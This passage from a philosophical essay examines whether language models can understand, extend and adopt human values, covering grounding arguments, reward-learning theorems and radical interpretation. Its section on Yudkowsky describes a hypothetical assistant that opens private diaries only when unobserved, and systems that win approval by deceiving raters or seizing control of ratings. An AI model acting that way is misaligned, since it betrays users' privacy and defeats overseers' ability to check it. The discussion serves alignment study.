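Their example has two people, A and B, living alone on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and eventually it can predict B's answers to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. When A describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, the octopus can congratulate her, because B used to answer similar news that way. But when a bear attacks A and she asks how to defend herself with some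 sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

The octopus has neither met a bear nor overheard anyone discussing one. Language models have read a great deal about bears and can give sensible advice to A. Bender and Koller could reply that good advice wouldn't show understanding. They may be right, but then the octopus's failure to help A is no longer evidence for their view.

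The octopus is also better placed to learn about values than about bears. Suppose A accuses B of breaking a promise, B makes an excuse, A rejects it and B apologises. Most of this quarrel takes place over the cable, where the octopus can observe it, whereas the bear was on the island, out of its reach.

### Strong and weak alignment

Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, tried to say more precisely what a system like the octopus lacks. They say a system has *weak alignment* if its outputs respect a value it doesn't understand. For example, a program can protect privacy by refusing to disclose anything on a list of types of personal data. *Strong alignment* requires the system to understand what human values are, reason about people's intentions, and represent what actions cause. They think a system needs all three abilities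 to notice that a value is at risk when nobody has mentioned it. They consider this especially important for a value like dignity, since nobody can list every way of violating it.

To illustrate the distinction, they gave seven prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in 2023 and 2024. Three prompts asked about dignity directly, and all three chatbots handled them well. The other four were less direct. In one, a wealthy family on a picnic finds that a pole for its canopy is missing and asks two servants to take turns holding up the corner. The user asks how often the servants should swap. ChatGPT and Copilot drew up schedules, although both could explain why Kant thought it wrong to use people merely as means. Across the twelve combinations of chatbot and indirect prompt, the authors recorded one success, two mixed results and nine failures.

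These results are now old, and it isn't clear that they measured an understanding of values. In another prompt, a man plans to serve guests a fish that was in his freezer during a week-long power cut. ChatGPT could explain that refrozen fish is unsafe but did not connect this with the power cut, so it seems to have missed a fact rather than a value. The canopy prompt does concern a value, but waiters also carry things while others relax, and reasonable people might disagree about whether holding up a canopy is degrading.

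The paper also reports a result about *word embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. One OpenAI embedding model placed "farness" among the closest neighbours of "fairness". This is weak evidence about understanding, because a language model processing a whole sentence can use much more information than the spelling of one word.

Khamassi and colleagues then adapted a thought experiment that John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following English rules for matching characters with other characters. His answers convince people outside that he understands Chinese, but he doesn't. Searle's rulebook could contain anything, including rules about what people intend and what their actions cause. Khamassi and colleagues replaced it with a dictionary that lists only how often each word follows a given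 sequence of words. They argue that a man using this dictionary would have no causal model of the world or of other people, and they think the same is true of language models.

But nobody could compile the dictionary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible sequences of ten words. People have written only a tiny fraction of them, so the man would find no entry for most new sentences. A language model assigns sensible probabilities to the next word even in sentences nobody has written, so it must have learned more general patterns than the dictionary contains. The thought experiment can't show whether those patterns include a causal model of people, which is a question for actual experiments.

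### Whether "unfair" is like "red" or "pain"

The argument that understanding requires experience is strongest for words like "red". In 1982 Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour from books and a black-and-white television. When she leaves and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what red looks like. Even before leaving, though, she could have said that tomatoes are red and that red often signals danger.

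Pain is relevant to morality, and some people are born unable to feel it. In *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and colleagues compared twelve such people with a control group. The two groups gave similar ratings to painful situations described in words and were about equally inclined to see pain in faces. But when they watched videos of injuries in which the victim showed no reaction, those who had never felt pain gave lower and more variable ratings. Second-hand knowledge of pain seems to have been enough when the pain was described or expressed, but not when they had to infer it from the injury alone. The study was small. Its participants had also experienced many other feelings, so a machine that has felt nothing might do worse.

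In *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) argue that moral words are different. They treat values such as fairness as *social objects*, which people create and change by communicating. A child learning the word "fair" first picks up her society's norms of behaviour, then learns to associate effort with deserving a reward, and gradually connects these ideas to the word. When she shouts "That's unfair!", she invokes all these connections. Her misunderstandings then become part of the shared concept through what she says and does.

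In Pock and colleagues' theory, a concept is the set of connections between one experience and others, and nothing in the theory restricts concepts to humans. A language model's training also builds up connections in response to errors. Pock and colleagues conclude that "disembodiment will do" for understanding a society's shared concepts. They think a body could even hinder this understanding, because bodily experience is particular to each person, whereas a social object consists of what many people share.

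This conclusion depends heavily on how Pock and colleagues define a concept. If a concept is only a set of connections, and text records those connections, then a good model of the text has the concept. Harnad would deny that connections between symbols are enough. Pock and colleagues also require the model to represent its society faithfully, and they warn that it may lose the values of cultures with strong oral traditions and few digital texts. They also concede that language models do not determine which context matters. Someone who says her pay is unfair has a particular comparison in mind, perhaps with a colleague who does the same job, and a model that represents every sense of "unfair" may still have to guess which one she means.

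Understanding "unfair" seems to depend less on experience than understanding "red" or "pain". You can point at a red thing, but to show someone that an arrangement is unfair, you usually have to explain who did what, who got what and what they had agreed. A reader can learn much of this from text.

However, judgements of fairness often depend on how things feel. If two flatmates split the housework equally and one has arthritis, whether the split is fair depends partly on how much scrubbing a floor hurts her. A model can learn from text that it hurts, because people with arthritis have written about it, but it would have to guess about a newly discovered disease. Harnad's zebra example suggests the same limit, since the description "a horse with stripes" only helps someone who already knows what horses and stripes are.

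Some sense of unfairness may not need language. In 2003 the primatologists Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported that capuchin monkeys, which would normally exchange a token for a piece of cucumber, often refused after seeing another monkey get a grape. Later researchers haven't reliably reproduced the result, and disappointment at not getting a grape could explain it. But if the result holds up as evidence of a sense of unfairness, people's talk about fairness builds on a reaction that is older than language.

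### What corrects a mistaken goal

The other objection applies even if a model understands values perfectly well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set it out in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He contrasts beliefs with goals: "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions." An engineer who overestimates the strength of a bridge may see it collapse. Similarly, a system that predicts badly in training gets a worse score and is adjusted to predict better. A mistaken goal need not cause any bad predictions, so it isn't corrected in the same way.

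One hypothetical assistant program leaves diaries closed because they are private, while another leaves them closed only if someone might find out it had opened them. If someone always might find out during training, the two programs behave identically and get the same scores. The second program has no false beliefs about diaries, people or its own training, and all its predictions may be correct even when it is alone with a diary and opens it.

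Yudkowsky's example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured only what helped our ancestors leave descendants, but it produced people who can travel to the Moon and who also use contraception. Their abilities carried over to situations their ancestors never faced, but the goal that selection "trained" them on did not. He thinks this is because all learners discover the same structure in the world, whereas an intelligent system can consistently pursue any of a huge number of goals. However, evolution is a single example, and developers can test and retrain a system far more directly than natural selection could.

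Yudkowsky doubts that developers can supply the correction that the world does not, for two reasons. First, they have no reliable measure of whether an output is aligned. They can measure whether a person approved of it, but a system can also win approval by deceiving the person, and a sufficiently powerful system could take control of the ratings. Second, human raters make systematic errors, which collecting more ratings doesn't remove.

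For example, suppose that 60 of 100 raters would, on reflection, prefer a short answer about the diary to a long one. If each rater randomly misclicks one time in ten, the short answer gets about 54 votes from those 60 raters and about 4 from the other 40. It still wins with about 58 votes, and more ratings make the result clearer. Suppose instead that nobody misclicks, but a third of those who would prefer the short answer choose the long one because long answers look thorough. The short answer now gets only 40 votes, and more ratings make a model trained on them more confident in the wrong result.

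Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AI system that carried out one crucial engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. That standard doesn't require the system to learn human values exactly, so pointing out that people disagree about trolley problems doesn't answer him. He also assumes a capable system will understand people well. In his view, the best explanation of raters' answers would also predict their mistakes, and a system could use that knowledge to exploit them.

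### Corrections from text and from people

Text does correct a model's beliefs about values, as in the earlier calculation with diaries. A false belief about what people value leads to bad predictions, like any other false belief. Yudkowsky can accept this, because knowing what people value isn't the same as wanting it. (Researchers have since argued over how much GPT-4's grasp of human wishes weakens his case.)

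Humans rely on one another, as well as on the physical world, to correct their values. Rathje (2024), in *Learning When Not to Measure*, says people grow up with both social feedback and explanations, which teach them principles and not only habits. A child who is told off for opening her sister's diary may also hear why her sister is upset. Rathje notes that social feedback can be harmful, as with peer pressure, and that many accounts of human ethics give people an "ethical compass" with which to resist it. Language models are trained on many explanations, but Rathje says they have no explicit counterpart to this compass. He leaves open whether they might develop one.

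Some bad conduct also has consequences for the person responsible, since a liar may lose her friends. But this mostly happens to liars who get caught, so they could learn to lie more carefully rather than to be honest. Parents have the same problem with their children, and most still manage to teach them honesty, perhaps because a child starts out with feelings much like their own. Nobody has shown that a language model starts with anything similar.

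Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, disputes Yudkowsky's claim that capabilities carry over to new situations better than alignment does. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), he argues that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, so good judgement should carry over further. For example, most people can tell whether a meal is good, but far fewer can cook one. He also points out that *reward models*, which score outputs during training in place of human raters, are often just a small network, or even a single layer, added to a large language model.

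A reward model adds only a small layer to a language model, which does suggest that the language model has already learned much of what it needs to evaluate outputs. But that layer learns from people's ratings, including ratings swayed by length, so its small size doesn't answer the point about systematic errors. The small size also shows only that a system can score conduct well, which the assistant that secretly opens diaries could do too. The forum comment *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* similarly argues that the main obstacle isn't that AI systems end up mistaken about what their supervisors want.

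The evidence on how trained values carry over is still early. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had trained on beforehand. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that the same training can lead to different goals, but it also means that developers can influence the result through text. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found, less encouragingly, that the effect of such documents faded as the tests became less like the training.

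### Whether humans must check the result

If human raters are unreliable, developers could try to improve the raters' judgement or build systems that correct for its flaws. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind took the first approach when they proposed combining people's ratings with those of AI systems. In a forum post about the proposal, they wrote that on questions of human values people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI. They thought AI was unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations unless someone asked them.

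A commenter named Charlie objected that people give different answers in different contexts and may even disagree with their own answer when asked about it, which would be a paradox if they were always accurate. He also expected AI systems to become good enough to predict people even in situations nobody has faced before.

Sophie Bridgers replied for the team that raters can certainly be wrong about their own values, for example when they are in a hurry. She meant that something is a human value only if humans actually hold it, so an action that nobody would endorse even under the best conditions for judging it isn't in line with human values. She conceded that "accurate" was misleading and suggested saying instead that humans are by definition the source of information about human values. As an example of better conditions, she described people deliberating over a series of questions and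 an AI system drafting a constitution from their deliberation. The people then criticise the draft, and the system points out where their criticisms contradict what they said earlier.

Charlie agreed that humans are the source, but he thought the plan to make them more accurate was doomed because people's conclusions change with what they happen to have read and how someone frames an argument. He also questioned the assumption that careful deliberation reveals someone's real values, since snap judgements may be an important part of being human. He wanted AI to learn a notion of human values that is robust to our inconsistency and disagreement. He argued that a committee reviewing an AI system's proposal is a physical system, so a good enough predictor could work out the committee's verdict without anyone holding the meeting.

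In her last reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Human-AI Complementarity*, Bridgers asked how anyone would know that the system had learned such a notion and that its predictions were accurate. She argued that people would have to keep checking, because values change and a system might behave differently once in use.

Bridgers has the stronger argument on this point. Suppose developers want to be 95% confident that a predicted committee disagrees with the real one less than 1% of the time. Even if they never find a disagreement, they need about 300 real meetings, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Those meetings would also provide little evidence about how well the prediction works for kinds of proposals the committee has never considered.

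Charlie's objection to deliberation is harder to answer. If two equally fair procedures lead the same people to opposite verdicts, checking a prediction against one of them won't show which verdict reflects their values. The team's own experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) don't resolve this, because they tested the team's methods on fact-checking, where a rating can be right or wrong regardless of what the raters think.

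### Felt reward as evidence

People also find out that they were wrong about their own values. Someone may train for years to be a lawyer, take a job and realise that she never wanted to be one. The AI alignment theorists John Wentworth and David Lorell asked what evidence could teach her this, given that no "is" implies an "ought". In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, they recall answering that the brain treats its own reward signals, such as pleasure and disgust, as evidence about what we value.

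Signals of this kind can mislead, and one of their examples involves eating ant larvae. A diner enjoys the dish, then learns what it is and feels disgusted. On reflection she discounts the disgust, because she would feel it about any insect. A simple calculation shows why this is reasonable. Suppose she starts out 50% confident that eating larvae conflicts with her values. If she had an 80% chance of feeling disgust when it does conflict and a 20% chance when it doesn't, feeling disgust should raise her confidence to 80%. If the chance was 80% in both cases, her confidence should stay at 50%.

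A commenter on *reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values* raised the case of a sadist who enjoys hurting people but doesn't want to and avoids it. If pleasure is evidence of what he values, it seems to be misleading here. The calculation about disgust suggests that if he knows his brain would produce this pleasure whatever he valued, the pleasure isn't evidence about his values. But then he needs another way to tell which signals to trust, and presumably he relies on values he already accepts.

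Wentworth and Lorell compare values to a fictional character, whom we can learn about only through pages or screens. They say that we learn about our values through reward signals. On this view, a language model has only second-hand evidence, from people's descriptions of what they learned this way. It has so many of these descriptions, including memoirs by disappointed lawyers, that it may know better than a law student how she is likely to feel about the job in ten years. But people leave things out and sometimes lie, and the model can't check their accounts by trying the job. The "reward" in reinforcement learning is a number that developers use to adjust the model, and nobody has shown that receiving it feels like anything to the model.

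### Which kinds of learning are at risk

The objection about meaning gives little reason to doubt that a model can predict human judgements. The octopus could predict B's ordinary replies without understanding them, and language models already predict people's average ratings of everyday conduct quite well. The objection is more serious for extending human values to new cases, especially when a judgement depends on how something feels and nobody has described it yet. If a prison introduced a new punishment, a model would have to infer how much it hurt, and the people in Danziger's study who had never felt pain tended to underestimate it when the victims showed no reaction. For adopting human values, the objection matters only if Hume was right that moral motivation comes from feeling, and if training can't provide a substitute.

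The objection about correction applies mainly to adoption, since the assistant that reads diaries in secret could explain well why this is wrong and still do it. The objection also applies to extension when a system learns from ratings, because raters' biases about familiar cases may carry over to new ones. It hardly applies to prediction, since a model can predict biased ratings as easily as careful ones.

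## Formal results: what behaviour leaves open and what text adds

If people's ratings are unreliable, developers could rely less on what people say about their values and more on what they do. *Inverse reinforcement learning* takes this approach. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the system looks for behaviour that produces a high total. The inverse method starts from someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

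To infer reward from behaviour, the method has to assume how well people pursue what they want. Early versions assumed that people choose the best available action. A common later version assumes that people are *noisily rational*, choosing each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Suppose Nadia takes cake instead of fruit at lunch nine times in ten. Under this assumption, she values cake more than fruit by ln 9, or about 2.2. But if she is trying to give up cake and usually fails, the estimate has the wrong sign, and another year of similar observations will make it more precise without correcting it.

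### Every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn from a person's behaviour when nobody knows how rational that person is. They describe behaviour as a *policy* π, which gives the person's action in every possible situation. They assume the observer already knows the whole policy, so more observation could not help. The person has a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, biases and lapses. A planner and a reward function explain the behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π.

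Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π. To prove it, let *p* be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. So behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function.

The problem doesn't depend on that one absurd planner. Suppose Nadia now always takes cake, and there are only three possible reward functions: she prefers cake, she prefers fruit, or she doesn't care. A planner picks cake or fruit for each reward function, so there are 2³ = 8 planners and 24 pairs of a planner and a reward function. Seeing her take cake rules out 12 pairs and leaves four for each reward function. An observer who began by treating all 24 pairs as equally likely therefore still gives each reward function a probability of one third.

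Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward doesn't change what Nadia prefers, and watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments would resolve most other ambiguities. Uncertainty about Nadia's rationality is a worse problem because it remains however many of her lunches we observe.

It also leaves a program that serves Nadia's lunch with no safe choice. If rewards run from −1 to 1, serving the wrong dish could lower her reward by as much as 2. A program that always serves cake risks that full loss, and one that flips a coin risks an expected loss of 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general theorem that, whatever a system does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible.

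### Why simpler explanations don't help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations, as scientists usually do when many theories fit the data, is not enough to infer a person's values from their behaviour. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and describe three "degenerate" explanations that are about as short as any explanation could be.

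| Planner | Reward function | Explanation of Nadia's lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: outputs her actual behaviour, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and takes cake anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She takes cake because taking cake is exactly what she wants |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates taking cake and always does what she hates most |

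The greedy explanation assumes that Nadia wants to do everything she does. That sounds sensible for what she does at lunch, but it also implies that if she leaves her umbrella on the train, she wanted to leave it there.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces Nadia's behaviour is a million bits long. Any explanation that fits must contain nearly that much information, because applying its planner to its reward function reproduces her behaviour. A programmer can turn the million-bit program into any of the degenerate explanations by adding a few lines, perhaps a hundred bits. So no explanation can be much shorter than the degenerate ones.

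A sensible explanation of Nadia's behaviour, such as that she likes cake, wants to lose weight and gives in when she is tired, has to include which of her choices were mistakes and how bad they were. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that her behaviour doesn't contain this information. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's irrationality would need countless details like this. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and the same person may change her mind when asked again. If each additional bit of information halves an explanation's probability, an explanation only 20 bits longer than its rivals is about a million times less likely.

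The claim that sensible explanations are more complex is a conjecture with mostly qualitative support, but a related result has been proved. For any planner *p*, there is a planner −*p* that does with each reward function what *p* would do with its opposite. Then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π, because the two reversals cancel. If *p* and *R* are the sensible explanation of Nadia's behaviour, another explanation fits equally well, is only a couple of minus signs longer, and implies that she wants the opposite of everything she wants. Preferring simpler explanations therefore can't separate the two, even if the conjecture is false.

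Armstrong and Mindermann note that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which "0" stands for the sensible explanation and every other explanation takes pages. Changing languages alters lengths by at most a fixed amount, but the designer can make that amount as large as they like. The results therefore hold only for "reasonable" languages, in which steps such as finding a maximum or adding a minus sign take little code, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. This caveat doesn't offer much hope of learning values from behaviour alone, since a designer would need to know which explanation was sensible before building a language that favoured it.

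### What an observer has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". The comparison is fairly loose, because "Nadia wants to eat less cake" is a descriptive claim about her values. Whether she ought to get what she wants is a separate question. Their result is surprising partly because it applies even to the descriptive claim.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or how rationally they pursue it, and that observed behaviour can't supply these assumptions. They infer that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about one another's motives and mistakes. They hope that a few modest assumptions would be enough, with data supplying the rest.

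Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that treating a systematically irrational person as noisily rational could be worse than keeping one's initial guess about her rewards. But with the correct model of her irrationality, her behaviour could reveal more about her rewards than a perfectly rational person's would. For example, a perfectly rational person who prefers cake to fruit takes cake every time, whether her preference is slight or strong. A noisy chooser who takes cake 60% of the time probably likes it a little more than fruit, and one who takes it 95% of the time probably likes it much more.

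An observer could also look inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand against Bob and calls instead of folding. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confident play that he has the better hand. Either goal would lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, her code might show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's play. But a reader would have to trust that a variable called "P_win" stands for her chance of winning.

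### Kasparov and the Monopoly money

Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of inverse reinforcement learning, questioned whether the theorem matters in practice. In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a game against IBM's computer Deep Blue. Russell said it would be ridiculous to suppose that Kasparov had been trying to lose and had won by mistake.

Armstrong agreed about Kasparov. But when playing chess against his young daughter, he had sometimes tried to lose without making it obvious. Sometimes he failed to lose because she didn't see the trick he had left for her. Someone with only a record of the moves might well conclude that he wanted to win. The difference lies in the context. Kasparov was playing in public with $700,000 at stake, and he would presumably play differently against a small daughter for 700,000 Monopoly dollars. Both currencies are coloured paper or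 cloth, and studying the notes closely would not reveal that one is worth more.

Armstrong later argued that language models can supply this context because they have learned people's normative assumptions from text. He described both chess games to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. It answered that Kasparov definitely wanted to beat the computer, and that against his daughter he probably cared more about encouraging her than about winning. The test was informal and used a handful of prompts. GPT-3 may have memorised the famous match from its training text, though that text is less likely to have included the game with his daughter.

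A reader of the proposal pointed out that text seldom explains people's goals accurately, but often describes what people with a given goal do. A model could use such descriptions to infer a person's goal from their behaviour. Suppose a strong chess player leaves his queen where his opponent can take it, and that players do this in 2% of games they want to win and 40% of games they want to lose. Suppose also that one player in a thousand wants to lose a championship game, and that half of parents want to lose to a small child. By Bayes' rule, after the blunder there is a 2% chance that the player wanted to lose the championship game, but a 95% chance that a parent wanted to lose to the child. The initial probabilities of one in a thousand and one half are normative assumptions that a model could estimate from writing but not from the moves.

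A language model also works somewhat like the specially designed programming language. Any set of probabilities defines a code in which likelier explanations are shorter. An explanation with a probability of 1/4 takes 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 takes about 10. A model trained on human writing will presumably give "she likes cake" a shorter code than "she hates cake and always does what she hates". This advantage over a general preference for simplicity comes from the people who wrote the text.

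People's assumptions about each other can be wrong. In 1851 the physician Samuel Cartwright classified enslaved people's attempts to escape as a mental illness. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, he attributed these attempts to a faulty planner when the reward function explained them. The people running away wanted to be free. A model that absorbed assumptions from such medical writing would predict Cartwright's diagnoses accurately but misread the people he diagnosed. Developers can learn from text which assumptions people make, but they still have to decide which ones to trust.

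Armstrong added two caveats. A model might handle the phrase "human flourishing" very well in text without meaning what we mean by it, which is the grounding problem again. Nobody has defined "human" or "flourishing" for every future situation, so a system would also have to extend both ideas to new cases as people would.

### Whether writers mean what they say

Writing is behaviour too, which makes Armstrong's proposal harder to defend. A policy covers everything a person does, including what she says and writes, so the theorem applies to text as well as to other behaviour. If a father tells his daughter after the game "I wanted to win", he may be telling the truth, or he may have wanted to lose and said this to spare her feelings. We can infer his goal from the sentence only if we assume he is sincere, which is another normative assumption.

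Philosophers worked on a version of this problem in the 1970s, under the name *radical interpretation*. Donald Davidson asked how anyone could understand a speaker whose language was completely unknown. In Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), the interpreter can't begin with detailed knowledge of the speaker's beliefs and intentions, and so has to work out beliefs and meanings together. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, the interpreter starts by finding out which sentences the speaker holds true, which is possible before knowing what the sentences mean. The interpreter then applies a *principle of charity*, choosing meanings that make the speaker mostly right. If someone utters an unfamiliar sentence whenever it starts to rain, it is more charitable to suppose that the sentence is about rain than that it is about sunshine and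 the speaker is wrong each time.

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis set a larger problem. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about his mind, and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts this with Davidson's version, in which the interpreter can use only behaviour. Lewis's interpreter can also use what happens inside Karl, much as one might read Alice's code.

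Lewis proposed six constraints on a correct interpretation. One, *Rationalization*, requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does, ideally so that no other action open to him has higher expected utility. His version of *Charity* requires Karl to believe and desire what we would in his place, allowing for his evidence and upbringing.

Rationalization excludes the anti-greedy explanation of Nadia's lunch, in which she always does what she hates most. It doesn't exclude the greedy explanation, in which everything she does is best by her own standards, or the indifferent one, in which all her options tie for best. Charity excludes the greedy explanation because people in Nadia's place don't want to lose their umbrellas, and the indifferent one because they do want some things. So Lewis's constraints together exclude all three explanations, which is the role Armstrong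 and Mindermann assign to normative assumptions.

Lewis took the constraints from our common-sense understanding of people, which he thought implicitly defines words like "belief" and "desire". If he was right, the assumption that people mostly pursue what they want is part of what "desire" means, not a guess added to the evidence. A state that always made Nadia avoid fruit wouldn't be a desire for fruit. This seems a good answer to the explanation that reverses all her desires, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a particular slice of cake was a treat or a lapse.

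By a similar argument, shared language makes it legitimate to assume sincerity, at least as a default. Another of Lewis's constraints, *Truthfulness*, says that speakers of a language share a convention of trying to utter sentences only when they are true, and of expecting the same from others. If everybody in a community said "I wanted to win" only after games they had wanted to lose, the sentence would mean that they had wanted to lose. A reader therefore doesn't have to rule out the possibility that everyone always lies about their goals.

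Lewis thought an interpreter could normally read Karl's beliefs from what he is disposed to say, unless Karl had "some special reason for deception or secrecy". A father comforting his daughter has such a reason, as does anyone whose reputation depends on seeming generous or unprejudiced. People probably have reasons to mislead about their values more often than about the weather. Lewis also admitted that he couldn't quite see how to state a corresponding principle for desires. Someone who sincerely writes "I never wanted the promotion" may be wrong about what they wanted.

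Text helps with some of these exceptions. People write about the lies others tell and their reasons for telling them, and novels often reveal that a character doesn't mean what she says. A model can learn from this when a statement may be insincere, though this still depends on most writers being sincere.

### How many interpretations remain

Davidson's teacher W. V. Quine argued that several translations will always fit a speaker's behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains his best-known example, in which a speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. Pointing at more rabbits won't settle whether the word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", because whenever one is present, so is the other.

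Lewis conceded some indeterminacy of this sort, but he refused to accept that two quite different accounts of someone's desires could both fit all the constraints perfectly. He wrote that proving otherwise would only show "that we have not yet found all the constraints". He could have said the same of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. All three agree that behaviour and simplicity aren't enough. The remaining question is whether the missing constraints are part of what "desire" means or whether an observer has to choose them.

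Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, are more doubtful that the constraints yield a single answer. They point out that charity is "in the eye of the beholder", since three interpreters with different desires and evidence will interpret the same person in three ways. Lewis and Davidson hoped decision theory would help, because a theorem by Ethan Bolker shows how to derive someone's degrees of belief and desire from her preferences if those preferences satisfy certain axioms. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that existing theories of this kind leave several interpretations standing, don't apply to ordinary people, or rely on information the interpreter couldn't have.

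They argue against the claim that physical facts alone fix what a person believes and wants. Understanding a text in a language the reader already shares with its author is much easier than working out beliefs and desires from physical facts. But their point about charity also applies to text. A nutritionist and a pastry chef might both interpret Nadia charitably and still disagree about whether her daily cake is a failure of will. A model trained on what both have written could predict either verdict, and Lewis's constraints wouldn't determine which it should use.

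Interpreting Nadia as one person among many may narrow the range of possible interpretations. Lewis's *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) revised the original proposal so that the right interpretation of Karl comes from the best overall scheme for people like him. Lewis compared this to a faulty pocket calculator, whose internal state counts as storing a certain number because the same state does so in other calculators of that model. Nadia's few remarks about her diet may be hard to interpret on their own, but thousands of other dieters have described wanting cake, eating it and regretting it. A language model is trained on far more of these accounts than any of her friends have read. Comparing her with other people still depends on the constraints, since reversing everybody's planners and rewards at once would fit all their behaviour just as well. Lewis accepted that Karl's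 attitudes are indeterminate where the best schemes conflict.

### Outcomes nobody has had to choose

Even a correct interpretation of everything Nadia has done would leave out most of what she cares about. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the *value generalization problem*. For example, he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had a chance to show this by running away from one. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want one either, because it would threaten the cousin's health.

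De Font-Reaulx argues that we can make such predictions because people value many things as means to other things. On his proposal, the value of an outcome *o* is

*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + the sum of Impact(*o*, *x*) over every other outcome *x* that *o* affects.

Here *r*(*o*) is the value of *o* in itself. In the simplest version, the impact on *x* works out as

Impact(*o*, *x*) = [*V*(*x*) − *V*(not *x*)] × [*P*(*x* given *o*) − *P*(*x* given not *o*)],

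where the probabilities are the person's own.

The formula can extend someone's values to a case nobody has discussed, such as the missing friend's diary. Suppose the value Nadia places on finding her friend is 100 higher than the value she places on not finding her, and reading the diary has a value of −3 to her in itself. If she thinks reading it would raise the chance of finding her friend by one percentage point, the total value of reading it is −3 + (0.01 × 100) = −2, and she will want to leave it closed. If she thinks reading it would raise the chance by ten percentage points, the total is −3 + (0.10 × 100) = 7, and she will want to read it.

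The calculation requires the 100 and the −3, but nobody writes down numbers like these. Inferring them from other choices requires assuming that Nadia's values fit together in roughly this way, which is a normative assumption about her planner. De Font-Reaulx cites neuroscientific studies that explain much of human motivation in terms of expected-value calculations. These studies support the assumption in general, but people facing two serious obligations are often inconsistent.

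De Font-Reaulx also criticises inverse reinforcement learning for losing the reasons behind people's choices, much as preference ratings do. If Miriam gets a flu vaccination, a system observing her might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, and miss that she wants to avoid flu. He doubts that statistical prediction can handle very personal or unprecedented situations, although he grants that Spotify predicts musical tastes well. A language model is also a statistical predictor, but it has been trained on explanations as well as choices, so it might have learned how people connect means with ends.

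His last example is a problem that better inference won't solve. A person wants to smoke only because they wrongly believe that smoking is nearly harmless. Even if a system understood both the desire and the mistake, its designers would still have to decide whether it should help the person get cigarettes.

### Whether alignment requires language

LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, makes the stronger claim that no system can be robustly aligned with human values without language. He starts from what economists call *principal–agent problems*, which can arise when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent). For example, a customer who orders groceries online wants fresh tomatoes, but the grocer may prefer to get rid of old ones.

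In the economists' model, conflicting aims cause no trouble if the customer has all the relevant information, because she could then write a contract that controls the grocer completely. But shared aims don't guarantee success. In a game where both players win if the agent guesses the number the principal is thinking of, they want the same thing but will usually lose. LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a problem of transferring information, and that complex values need a medium that can carry complex information. He thinks only language is flexible enough, because speakers can combine a limited stock of words into an unlimited number of new messages. He doesn't regard inverse reinforcement learning as a counterexample, partly because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

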